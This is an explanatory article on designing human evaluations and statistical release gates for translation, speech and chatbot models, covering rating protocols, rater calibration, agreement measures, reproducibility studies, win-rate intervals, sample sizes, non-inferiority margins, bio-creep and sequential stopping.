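Speech engineers have for decades shared a standard for laboratory listening tests, Recommendation P.800 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In an absolute rating, listeners hear one recording and score it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In a comparison rating, they hear two and score the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (much better).

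Because the playing order varies, the analyst reverses the sign of the score whenever the candidate came first. Suppose two listeners hear the candidate second and answer +2 and 0, while two others hear it first and answer −1 and +1. The candidate's scores are then +2, 0, +1 and −1, which average +0.5, halfway between "about the same" and "slightly better".

ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), known as P.808, adapts these tests for people who listen at home on their own devices. ITU gives guidance on test material, experimental design and procedure, and presents the method as a complement to laboratory tests. P.808 covers only listening tests, and ITU describes conversational tests with crowd workers as still under study. A company could therefore use P.808 to compare two synthetic voices, but would need further rules to compare two voice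 assistants in conversation.

Translation evaluation has moved from overall marks towards lists of errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and labels it major or minor. A formula turns the errors into a score, where lower is better. If a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, a translation with one major mistranslation and two minor style errors scores 7. Because the weights are fixed, raters don't decide for themselves how much accuracy matters relative to style. They can still differ in strictness, as Riley and colleagues observed, because one rater may label an error minor when another would label it major.

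Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter successor to MQM, drops the error categories. Raters highlight errors, mark how severe each one is, then give an overall score. WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, once had judges rate fluency out of five and now usually uses ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, which professional annotators judged with ESA for most languages and MQM for two language pairs. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, using a contrastive form of ESA that brings direct comparison back into the task (WMT, 2026).

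When deciding whether to release a new version of a translation model, engineers get more use from a list of its errors than from preference ratings alone. If the new version wins 55% of comparisons but makes twice as many major mistranslations as the version in use, engineers can see from the list what to fix.

Other kinds of generated text have no equally detailed standard for running a human evaluation, but they do have one for describing it. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (HEDS; Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form that covers a single experiment in which raters assess a set of directly comparable systems under one design. One round of a release gate fits that definition. If a company fills in the form every time, its staff can see what changed from one round to the next. However, two companies could complete it correctly and still run very different tests.

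### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Meta needed to compare translation quality across languages, but a person who can judge Hindi translations usually can't judge Zulu ones. A higher score for Hindi might therefore mean better translations or more lenient raters. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, addressed this problem with a new scale, XSTS, and a set of examples that every rater scores.

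XSTS measures how well a translation keeps the meaning of the original. Raters give 1 if the two sentences have very little in common, 3 if they differ only in unimportant details, 4 if they are paraphrases, and 5 if they match in meaning and style. Clumsy wording doesn't lower the score, because Meta was testing translations of social media posts, which were often clumsy themselves.

All the raters knew English, so they could all score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one machine translation and one human translation. Meta chose pairs that earlier raters had agreed on, covering the range from very poor to excellent. If the agreed average for this set is 3.0 and a rater's average is 3.2, that rater is 0.2 points too lenient, and Meta subtracts 0.2 from the rater's other scores.

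For a whole language panel, Meta takes the median score for each shared pair and averages these medians. Then

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} + (\text{agreed average} - \text{panel's average on the shared set})$$

Translations from Hindi into English had the highest raw score, 4.94, while Portuguese had 4.61. After adjustment for how strict each panel was, Hindi fell to 4.64 and Portuguese rose to 4.65. The Hindi panel had been about 0.30 points too lenient and the Portuguese panel slightly strict, so Hindi's entire lead came from the raters. Bulgarian, whose panel was unusually strict, rose from 3.70 to 4.19.

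The method is hard to verify because nobody knows the true scores. Licht and colleagues argue that the new order is more plausible, because Portuguese is closer to English than Hindi is and has far more training data. The adjustment also modestly raised the correlation with an automatic measure, from 0.80 to 0.85.

The method has two weak points. A rater may be lenient when comparing two English sentences but strict when comparing English with Hindi, and a constant shift assumes that a rater is equally lenient towards good and bad translations. When Meta used the scores for human translations as a second fixed point alongside the shared set, Georgian ended up with a score of 0.90, below the scale's minimum of 1.

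Licht and colleagues had production decisions in mind, such as whether a system is good enough for users in a given language. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on Meta's later work on translation for many languages, used XSTS and shared calibration sets to determine which language pairs reached particular levels of quality.

When the same raters score both versions, the adjustment cancels out. The adjustment does matter when the gate also has a minimum standard, such as no language scoring below 4.0. A shared set also helps the company detect changes in the panel. If raters gave the set an average of 3.0 in March and 3.3 in April, the company knows to check its recruitment and training before it interprets the new results.

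### What agreement between raters measures

The simplest measure of rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of those matches would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Each prefers the candidate 50 times, the current version 30 times and neither 20 times, and they give the same verdict on 62 pairs. Chance would give 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% agreement, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

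High raw agreement can thus overstate how consistent annotators are. When Mei and colleagues tested their own annotators on yes-or-no questions, agreement was 81% but kappa was 0.51. By the formula above, about 61% of answers would have matched by chance.

Low agreement sometimes comes from a badly designed task. Otani and colleagues compared ordinary rating labels with more specific ones, such as asking whether an image looked real or AI-generated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for larger groups and graded scales. The specific wording raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption. Of the 37 image generation papers they surveyed, 20 included human evaluation. None of those 20 reported agreement, so readers couldn't tell whether their results had similar problems.

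At other times, raters disagree because people want different things. Suppose half of a chatbot's users always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. Raters who represent those users would agree no more often than chance when comparing a short reply with a long one, even though each rater is consistent. The company could raise agreement by telling all raters to prefer short answers, but the result would then reflect its instructions more than its users' preferences.

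A company can show some pairs to the same rater twice to help find out why raters disagree. If raters contradict themselves, the task is probably unclear, but if they repeat their verdicts and still disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes. Low agreement about tone is unsurprising, but low agreement about whether a reply gives the wrong date suggests that someone isn't checking.

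A gate can also tolerate much disagreement on single items if the differences average out. Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of professional translators ranked competing systems, using a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For English to Chinese, agreement averaged only 0.29 on individual documents but 0.85 on the overall ranking. The raters for English to German agreed more on individual documents (0.40) but less on the overall ranking (0.69). A company that looked only at agreement on individual documents would have wrongly judged the English to German panel more dependable.

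### What happens when researchers repeat an evaluation

The most direct test of a protocol is to run it again with new people. CiTIUS's *ReproHum* describes a plan for about 20 laboratories to carry out more than 50 coordinated reruns of human evaluations from the previous ten years. Only 13% of the papers the project considered had enough obtainable information and low enough barriers for a rerun, and all but one of the experiments it then selected had flaws.

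The organisers therefore agreed on a common version of each experiment and planned for two laboratories to run it separately. Each rerun covers one quality question on one dataset. The laboratories get the same information and may not discuss their work with each other. ReproNLP, a related series of workshop tasks, collects the results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) adds eight reruns of six studies, in what will probably be the last edition.

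Belz and colleagues measure how much a score varies between the original evaluation and its reruns. They divide the standard deviation by the mean, correct for the small number of results, and express the answer as a percentage. They call anything up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium, and higher values poor. Of the 26 evaluations in their combined results for 2023 to 2025, 8 are good, 13 medium and 5 poor.

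Repeating an evaluation sometimes gives the same ranking even when the scores change. In one study, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The new system averaged 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the rerun, while an older baseline fell from 4.08 to 3.14. The new system was clearly ahead both times. But if the researchers had rerun only the new system and compared its 3.85 with the baseline's old 4.08, they would have concluded that the new system was worse. For the same reason, a release gate should have raters score the version in use again in every round instead of reusing its old score.

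In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation of fact-check explanations. They also got scores slightly different from the original, but the main conclusions held. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an earlier result on the fluency of generated text. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one response over the other. In a release gate, such a shift could change the number of outright losses even if the win rate stayed the same.

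The case closest to a release gate compared two systems for summarising documents. Raters ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2, and the average ranks correspond to win rates for the newer system of 59.5% in the original study, 53% in one rerun and 48.5% in the other. If release had required a win rate of at least 50%, the newer system would have passed twice and failed once. The study used four raters and at most 67 items, so chance could explain much of the spread, but many published evaluations are about that size.

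Other reruns matched the original results much more or much less closely. When about 120 raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text, two laboratories reproduced the order of all four systems. But when two raters checked scientific definitions for errors, the share of definitions with errors for the three systems was 16%, 33% and 67% in the original study and 57%, 51% and 54% in the rerun, so the fourfold difference between the best and worst systems almost disappeared.

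Belz and colleagues found that evaluations with more raters tended to be more repeatable, and that seven of the eight with variation below 11 offered raters no more than three possible answers. Relative judgements had an average variation of 16.35, against 23.06 for direct ratings. These differences are between unlike studies, so they don't prove that adding raters or switching to comparisons would have the same effect within one company. In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) also found that repeatability depended on the type of system, the evaluation method and how closely the experiments matched.

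Riley and colleagues tested design choices more directly. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of those ratings. They measured the chance that a second study would agree with every clear difference found in the first. With only two versions, this is the chance that the second study puts the same version ahead when the first has found a clear winner.

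Having one rater judge all the translations of a document roughly doubled this chance for English to German, compared with assigning translations freely. In pairwise comparison, the same rater always judges both outputs. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once also worked better than rating half as many documents twice. Tencent's practice of having three evaluators judge every question may still be justified, because Riley and colleagues used professional translators. Less experienced raters make more individual mistakes, so a second or third opinion may be more useful.

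A company can test how stable its decision is without paying for new ratings by repeatedly removing some raters at random, recomputing the win rate, and counting how often the decision changes. *STABLEVAL* (2026) similarly defines an evaluation as perfectly stable if the ranking stays the same whichever subset of raters supplies the judgements.

### Two checks on the protocol

The self-comparison check uses the current version as both the baseline and the candidate. The model answers each prompt twice, and raters compare the replies without knowing that they came from the same version. With 1,000 comparisons and a fifth of them tied, chance will usually keep the win rate between about 47% and 53%. A result of 58% would point to a fault, perhaps a shorter length limit on one side or a script that failed to shuffle the replies.

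The same data show how many false alarms to expect. If the company divides 1,000 prompts into 20 topics of 50, at least one topic will probably have a win rate of 40% or less by chance. Engineers who have seen this happen with identical versions are less likely to cancel a good update because of one weak topic.

But a panel that clicked at random would also produce about 50% and pass the self-comparison check, so the company needs a test where the right answer isn't a tie. It can save both versions' outputs from an earlier release in which the new version clearly beat the old one, and have raters judge them again whenever the protocol changes.

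Suppose the company wants to replace a three-way choice with a six-way one. It randomly divides its raters into two groups in the same week and gives both groups the same 1,000 stored pairs. If the newer version wins 56% under the old form and 50% under the new one, the six-point gap is too large to put down to chance, and it can't come from the models because both groups rated the same outputs. Running both forms together also keeps a change in the panel from being mistaken for an effect of the form.

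The rerun measures how much the protocol affects the result, but not which form is better. For an old release, the company may have A/B test results that can help decide this. If users in those tests also favoured the newer version, the form that detects the difference is probably the one to keep.

### When a fixed protocol goes stale

If a protocol never changes, inputs that once separated good systems from bad ones eventually become easy for all of them, which is why Kocmi and colleagues built harder tests for WMT in 2025. Otani and colleagues object to comparative tests in general on related grounds, because image generators improve so quickly that any shared baseline soon becomes outdated. This is a serious problem for a public ranking, but less so for a release gate, whose baseline changes with every launch.

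Developers can also train a model to do well on the measure used to test it. Otani and colleagues give the example of LAFITE, an image generator whose training rewarded images that CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, scored as a good match for the caption. On an automatic measure that also uses CLIP, LAFITE scored 0.82 and real photographs scored 0.76. When human raters judged how well the images matched their captions, the photographs scored 4.78 out of 5 and LAFITE scored 3.73. In translation, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use re-ranking, which means generating several translations and picking the one with the best estimated quality.

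Human judgement costs too much for developers to optimise against it thousands of times a day, but models can still become tuned to it because companies also train them on people's preferences. If the raters who supply those preferences follow the same instructions as the raters at the release gate, any weakness the two groups share, such as a liking for long answers, will favour the candidate both in training and at the gate. Separate panels and differently worded questions reduce the overlap.

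Changing the protocol between rounds, and never during one, best answers both objections. For a launch decision, the two versions must be judged at the same time under the same rules. Keeping those rules for years mainly helps track long-term trends, and re-evaluating an old pair of versions after each revision can show how much the revision disrupts the trend data. WMT has moved from marks out of five to rankings, then to a 100-point scale, and later to error annotation. Its published plan included the switch to contrastive ESA for 2026. A company can document its own changes by numbering each version of its protocol and recording that number beside every win rate.

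## From judgements to a decision: win rates, margins and sample sizes

Suppose an evaluation round follows a fixed protocol and produces 1,000 independent comparisons, each on a different input. The candidate wins 460, loses 420 and ties 120. With ties counted as half, its win rate is (460 + 60) / 1,000, or 52.0%. Whether the company should release the candidate depends on how much chance could have affected that win rate and on what the company requires the results to show.

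### One result under two rules

To measure the effect of chance, give each comparison a score of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average score is the win rate *p*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(W + \tfrac{1}{4}T)/N - p^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.49 - 0.2704}{1000}} \approx 0.0148$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons. The true rate is the one the company would get if raters could judge every input of this kind. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, here from about 49.1% to 54.9%, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of rounds.

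A sign test, which ignores ties and treats each of the 880 decided comparisons as a coin toss, gives a similar result. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would win 440 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.8. Its 460 wins are 1.35 standard deviations above that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time (p ≈ 0.18). The usual threshold is 5%, so the round hasn't shown that the candidate is better.

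Under a superiority rule, the company releases the candidate only if the whole interval lies above 50%. This candidate fails, because its interval starts at 49.1%. Under a non-inferiority rule, the company first sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept against the current version. With a margin of three percentage points, the whole interval must lie above 47%, so the same candidate passes.

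A true win rate of 47% means six more losses than wins in every 100 comparisons, for example 41 wins, 47 losses and 12 ties. The rule has to apply to the lower end of the interval, because if the company looked only at the measured win rate, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 47% would pass in about half of all rounds. If the whole interval has to be above 47%, that candidate passes in one round in 40.

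Passing the non-inferiority rule doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) sorts updates into three groups: improved, worsened, or unchanged within a tolerance. The paper studies accuracy, but the same groups work for win rates. With a tolerance of three points each way, the example rules out "worsened". Its interval extends above 53%, so it can't rule out "improved" or establish "unchanged".

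### Which rule to use

A superiority test suits a change whose only purpose is to make outputs better. Every release disrupts users accustomed to the old version and may contain undiscovered regressions, so an update with no demonstrated benefit is hardly worth the risk.

Non-inferiority suits a candidate with advantages that raters can't see. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost, simpler implementation and easier interpretation as examples. A chatbot that costs half as much to run or fixes a security problem doesn't also need to write better answers.

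Many updates need both a superiority test and a non-inferiority test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. For live experiments, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines superiority tests on the metrics a change should improve with non-inferiority tests on "guardrail" metrics, which the change must not harm. A company that had retrained its chatbot to give better step-by-step instructions could require a clear win on requests for instructions and a loss of no more than three points on all other requests.

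The margin is harder to choose than the rule. One approach is to base it on how much results vary when the same model is retrained. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) found that retraining a model from different random starting points changed its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by about 1.3 points on average, and tested margins of 0.5 and 1 point. A chatbot company could similarly train the current version twice and have raters compare the results. But this measures only the variation that engineers can't control, and the loss users would tolerate may be larger or smaller.

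It seems better to base the margin on what the company gets in return for it. A candidate that cuts running costs by 5% might justify a margin of one point, and one that cuts them by half might justify three. Results from past releases can help if the company knows how users reacted to versions that raters had slightly disliked. Either way, the margin belongs in the written plan with the rest of the pass rule.

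### How many comparisons a decision needs

Suppose there are no ties and the true win rate is close to 50%. The standard error after *n* comparisons is then about 0.5/√*n*. To count as better at the 5% level, the candidate's measured rate must exceed 50% by 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of rounds, the true rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. If *d* is the distance between the true rate and 50%, then

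$$d = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.40}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 in the last formula is 1.40 squared, and it matches the 1.96 in the 95% interval only by coincidence. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the constant rises to 2.63, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends for planning.

| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance | Comparisons for a 90% chance |
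| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,052 |
| 52.5% | 3,136 | 4,208 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 50.2% | 490,000 | 657,500 |

Halving the difference from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Petrova and colleagues paid their participants about £2.25 per comparison. At that price, an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% costs about £1,800, compared with about £7,100 for 52.5% and £1.1 million for 50.2%. Only A/B tests with very large numbers of users can realistically detect a difference as small as the last one. When a company publishes win rates, as Meta did for its chatbot versions, the number of comparisons therefore matters as much as the percentage.

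Ties reduce the spread of the scores, so the company can multiply *n* by the share of comparisons that aren't ties. A candidate with a true win rate of 52% and 12% ties needs 0.88 × 1.96 / 0.02², or about 4,300 comparisons. The round in the example had only 1,000, which gave it about a 27% chance of showing that such a candidate was better. The candidate was therefore likely to fail the superiority rule, as it did, even if its true win rate was 52%.

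For a non-inferiority rule, *d* is the distance between the true rate and the lowest acceptable one. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current version and the margin is three points, *d* is 0.03. An 80% chance of passing then takes about 2,200 comparisons without ties, or 1,900 with 12% ties. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance of passing is just over one half. A company that runs small rounds and insists on a narrow margin will therefore reject many updates that do no harm. To avoid this, it has to pay for more judgements or accept a wider margin.

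Few published studies report what size of difference they could have detected. *SceneSmith* (2026), which describes a system for generating indoor scenes, is an exception. Its 205 participants gave 3,051 valid responses across 14 comparisons of the system with other systems or with reduced versions of itself. The researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting win rates of 63% or more, and note that detecting rates of 53 to 55% would need six to 18 times as many responses. Their sample was reasonable for comparing quite different systems but would be too small for testing most updates to a mature product.

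Differences between systems are often small even when the systems come from different companies. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* covers 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six of them, the preferred model won between 50 and 60% of the votes. The median pair in that group would have needed about 500 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Pairs this close made up 14% of the comparisons in a set of image preferences and 41% in a set of programming tasks.

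The same paper recommends estimating *d* from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In its example, a candidate wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies a full round of about 730 judgements. The 56% is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from about 42% to 70%. A pilot that small can reveal a huge difference or a confusing form, but a company can plan the full round more reliably by setting *d* to the difference that would change its decision.

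When outputs are short, software can spare raters some work by finding inputs on which both versions give the same answer. Two models can't differ in accuracy on those inputs, so the method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) asks people to label only the others. In tests, it needed a median of 327 labels when it needed any, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. Its guarantees don't cover judgements of chat quality, but a translation company could still record a tie without paying a rater whenever both versions translate a menu label identically, provided those ties stay in the total. This would save little work on long chatbot replies, because two of them will almost never match word for word.

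### Why 3,000 ratings may count as 1,667

The formulas so far assume that judgements are independent, but when three raters judge the same pair of replies, their verdicts are correlated. If the candidate's reply contains an obvious mistake, all three will probably vote against it, and the second and third votes add little information about how the candidate performs on other inputs.

If *m* raters judge each input and *r* is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same input, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

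$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)r$$

With three raters per input and a correlation of 0.4 between their ratings, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.8. If the company collects 3,000 ratings on 1,000 inputs, they give the same precision as 3,000 / 1.8, or about 1,667, independent ratings. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible for questions of taste. *PainterBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing, from a collection of more than 11,000 drawings.

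This can reverse a decision. If the 460 wins, 420 losses and 120 ties had come from ten raters judging the same 100 inputs, with a correlation of 0.4, the design effect would be 4.6 and the interval would run from about 45.8% to 58.2%. The candidate would then fail the non-inferiority rule it passed before.

The company gets the most from its money by using a new input for every rating, if it has enough inputs. If inputs are scarce, having more people rate each one helps, but 1,000 inputs can never provide more information than 1,000 / 0.4, or 2,500, independent ratings. Repeated inputs are hardly a problem on Chatbot Arena, because visitors supply their own prompts and rarely repeat one. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, allowing for repeated prompts barely changed the margins of error.

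Ratings by the same person are correlated too. Suppose 50 raters judge 20 inputs each, and one of them always prefers longer answers. If the candidate writes longer answers, that rater's 20 votes will lean towards it. The design effect formula also applies here, with *m* as the number of inputs per rater. A correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so 1,000 ratings are as informative as about 510 independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in real data. When the researchers accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from nine to 20 on another.

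If some inputs were rated more than once, an analyst can average the ratings of each input first and calculate the interval from those averages. To account for differences between raters as well, the analyst can repeatedly draw random samples of both inputs and raters, recompute the win rate each time, and see how much it varies.

### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority rule accepts small losses by design, and each update that passes becomes the yardstick for the next. To see how losses accumulate, it helps to have a model that links the results of different comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, gives each version a hidden score *s* and sets the probability that version *A* beats version *B* at

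$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%. A win rate of 47% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.47 / 0.53), or about −0.12. The model doesn't allow for ties, so counting a tie as half a win is an approximation. Score differences add up over successive updates, so if five updates in a row each win only 47% against the version before, the fifth scores 0.60 below the original and has a predicted win rate of about 35% against it.

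| Updates since the original | Win rate against the previous version | Predicted win rate against the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 47% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 47% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 47% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 47% | 35.4% |

If the company applies its rule to the lower end of the interval, five updates in a row with a true win rate of 47% are very unlikely to all pass. Updates with slightly smaller losses pass more often, especially with larger samples. A candidate with a true win rate of 48% and 12% ties clears the 47% limit in about 10% of rounds with 1,000 comparisons, but in 57% of rounds with 10,000. The rule allows this because 48% is within the margin, but five such updates leave a model that wins about 40% against the original.

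When each trial compares a new drug only with the last approved one, a series of trials can lead to the approval of worse and worse drugs, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for medical software, measuring the share of ill patients a model detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. The margin was five points on each measure. Every new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two, so both dropped by 1.25 points every two updates. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, it eventually approved a model that was significantly worse than the first on both measures.

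Comparing new versions only with the first version can also fail. In a second simulation, versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Once the model was well ahead of the original, new versions could pass a test against the original despite almost any decline, and that policy performed worst. Testing against the latest version gave the best average performance in this case. To counter creep, Feng and colleagues required each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved earlier.

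A company with dozens of past versions can't have raters compare a candidate with all of them, but it can keep one as a fixed reference and require each candidate to pass against both that version and the current one. In the table above, the second update has a true win rate of 44% against the original. With 1,000 comparisons, it would have to win almost 50% of them for its whole interval to be above 47%, which would practically never happen. The extra comparison doubles the cost of a round, but a company with frequent small updates could run it only every few months.

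The reference needs replacing from time to time, or it becomes too easy to beat. Feng and colleagues maintain a series of benchmarks in which an approved version becomes the new benchmark only if it is superior to the previous one. A company could choose its reference by the same rule, so that it never knowingly lowers the standard.

Changing inputs are a harder problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier statistical protections against bio-creep hold only if the data distribution stays the same. Users' requests to a chatbot change, and a year-old reference was trained on nothing from the past year. A candidate could easily beat it on questions about recent events despite having become worse at everything else. Evaluators should leave those questions out of the comparison with the reference.

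### When preferences go in circles

The 35% in the example is a prediction based on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that all versions fit on one scale from worst to best. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that no set of scores can describe preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons.

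For example, suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank three versions A, B, C from best to worst. Another third care most about warmth and rank them B, C, A, while the rest want short answers and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A company could replace C with B, then B with A, and then A with a model identical to C. Each update would win 67% of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict an 89% win rate for the last version against the first, but the two are identical, so the real rate would be 50%.

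A fixed reference would expose this cycle at the second update, because A wins only 33% against C. But no version beats both of the others, so the company would have to decide whether accuracy, warmth or brevity matters most. Separate questions about each would be more useful than another overall win rate.

Cycles this strong are probably rare between successive versions, which are usually similar, but milder ones are plausible whenever updates alternate between, say, friendlier and more concise answers. A direct comparison with the older version is therefore better evidence than a figure calculated from a chain of separate rounds.

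### Many groups, many candidates and many updates

The more groups of inputs a company checks separately, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on two identical versions, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so 20 topics would each have a threshold of 0.25%. Balachandran divides the allowed error among groups in this way, which supports verdicts such as "safe overall, but worse in one region". *SceneSmith* uses a more lenient correction for its 28 tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. The lenient correction often makes sense for a release gate, because a false alarm leads only to a second look, while a missed regression reaches users.

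Proving that no group has become worse is much harder. With a margin of three points and no ties, a candidate exactly as good as the current version needs about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing on one topic, so 20 topics would need about 44,000. Even then, if the results were independent, the candidate would pass on all 20 only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20). A more realistic plan sets firm margins, of perhaps ten points, for three or four major groups and treats results for the rest as warnings.

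Suppose the candidate has a win rate of only 36% over 50 comparisons on travel questions, with 12% ties. The p-value is about 0.035, which is unremarkable for the worst of 20 topics. The company can collect 400 new comparisons on travel questions and ignore the original 50, which drew attention only because they looked bad. If the true win rate is 40%, the new result will almost certainly show a loss. Rare harms need a different kind of bound, because a few dangerous replies barely change any group's win rate.

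The same problem arises when engineers test several candidates and keep the best. If ten variants are all exactly as good as the current version, and each goes through a separate round of 1,000 comparisons, the highest win rate will average about 52.3%. The 52.0% in the example would therefore be no evidence of improvement if the candidate had been picked from ten in this way, and the candidate would need a fresh round of comparisons.

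Errors also accumulate over the years. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, consider AI systems that analyse data and keep changing. If every proposed version is bad and each has a probability η of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one of *G* versions gets through is

$$1 - (1 - \eta)^G$$

If every candidate were bad and each had a 2.5% chance of passing, monthly updates would carry about a 26% chance of at least one bad release in a year. Most real candidates are not bad, so the actual risk is lower. Both Sun and colleagues and Balachandran limit the total risk by giving later updates a shrinking share of a fixed error budget. If the total is 5%, the first update might get 3.04%, the second a quarter as much and the tenth a hundredth as much. The tenth round would then need about two and a half times as many comparisons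 as the first to have the same chance of passing a good candidate.

That trade-off seems reasonable for medical software. It is harder to justify for a chatbot, where the company can return users to the old version and comparison with a fixed reference would reveal a lasting decline. Sun and colleagues' other warning applies to both. If developers repeatedly see results on the same test cases, they can end up with a version that does well on those cases and badly on new ones, and no correction to the threshold will reveal the problem.

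### Stopping early

Judgements arrive over days, and a company may want to stop paying for them once the answer looks clear. But stopping this way invalidates an ordinary significance test. If the company checks after every 200 comparisons, up to 1,000, and stops the first time p drops below 0.05, the chance of declaring two identical versions different rises from 5% to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a false positive.

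Group sequential tests, which medical researchers use in clinical trials, set a stricter threshold for every check. In the statistician Stuart Pocock's version, five planned checks each require a difference of about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall error at 5%. However, a round that runs to the end needs roughly a fifth more comparisons. Companies can also plan to stop for futility, when a candidate has become very unlikely to pass.

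Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this method to a decision much like a release gate. They took pairs from the top 15 models on a leaderboard for interpreting images, and treated one model in each pair as the version in use. Testing stopped when the other was at least two points better with 95% confidence, or when a gain of that size became unlikely. Across 100 random pairs, testing used an average of 63% of the examples in a fixed sample.

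The study used benchmark scores, with a language model instead of human raters marking the answers. Arviv and colleagues suggest that the method would work for human annotation, but they didn't test it. The saving also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. In a separate experiment, pairs that differed by more than two points usually needed less than 40% of the examples, while pairs within about 1.2 points typically needed all of them. Successive versions of one product are often that close, so a company can't count on saving a third of its rating budget.

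Other methods let the company check the results after every judgement. Zhou and colleagues use one based on betting. For example, a gambler might start with £1 and stake a tenth of the current total on the candidate before each comparison. A win multiplies the total by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of the total ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches £20 and conclude that the candidate is better.

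In the worked example, 460 wins and 420 losses would leave the gambler with about 66p. Even the best fixed stake, which nobody could have known in advance, would have left only about £2.50. A candidate that truly wins 65% of decided comparisons would typically reach £20 after about 120 of them, while one that wins 55% would need around 600. Checking continuously therefore saves the most comparisons when the candidate is much better than the current version, and a similar bet against the candidate would quickly detect one that is much worse.

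The order in which human judgements arrive also matters. The first 200 may come from the fastest raters, from one time zone or from the shortest prompts. If the company stops there, its result reflects those raters and prompts rather than the planned sample. The company can reduce this risk by assigning the work in batches, each with the full mix of topics and raters, and checking the result only when a batch is complete.

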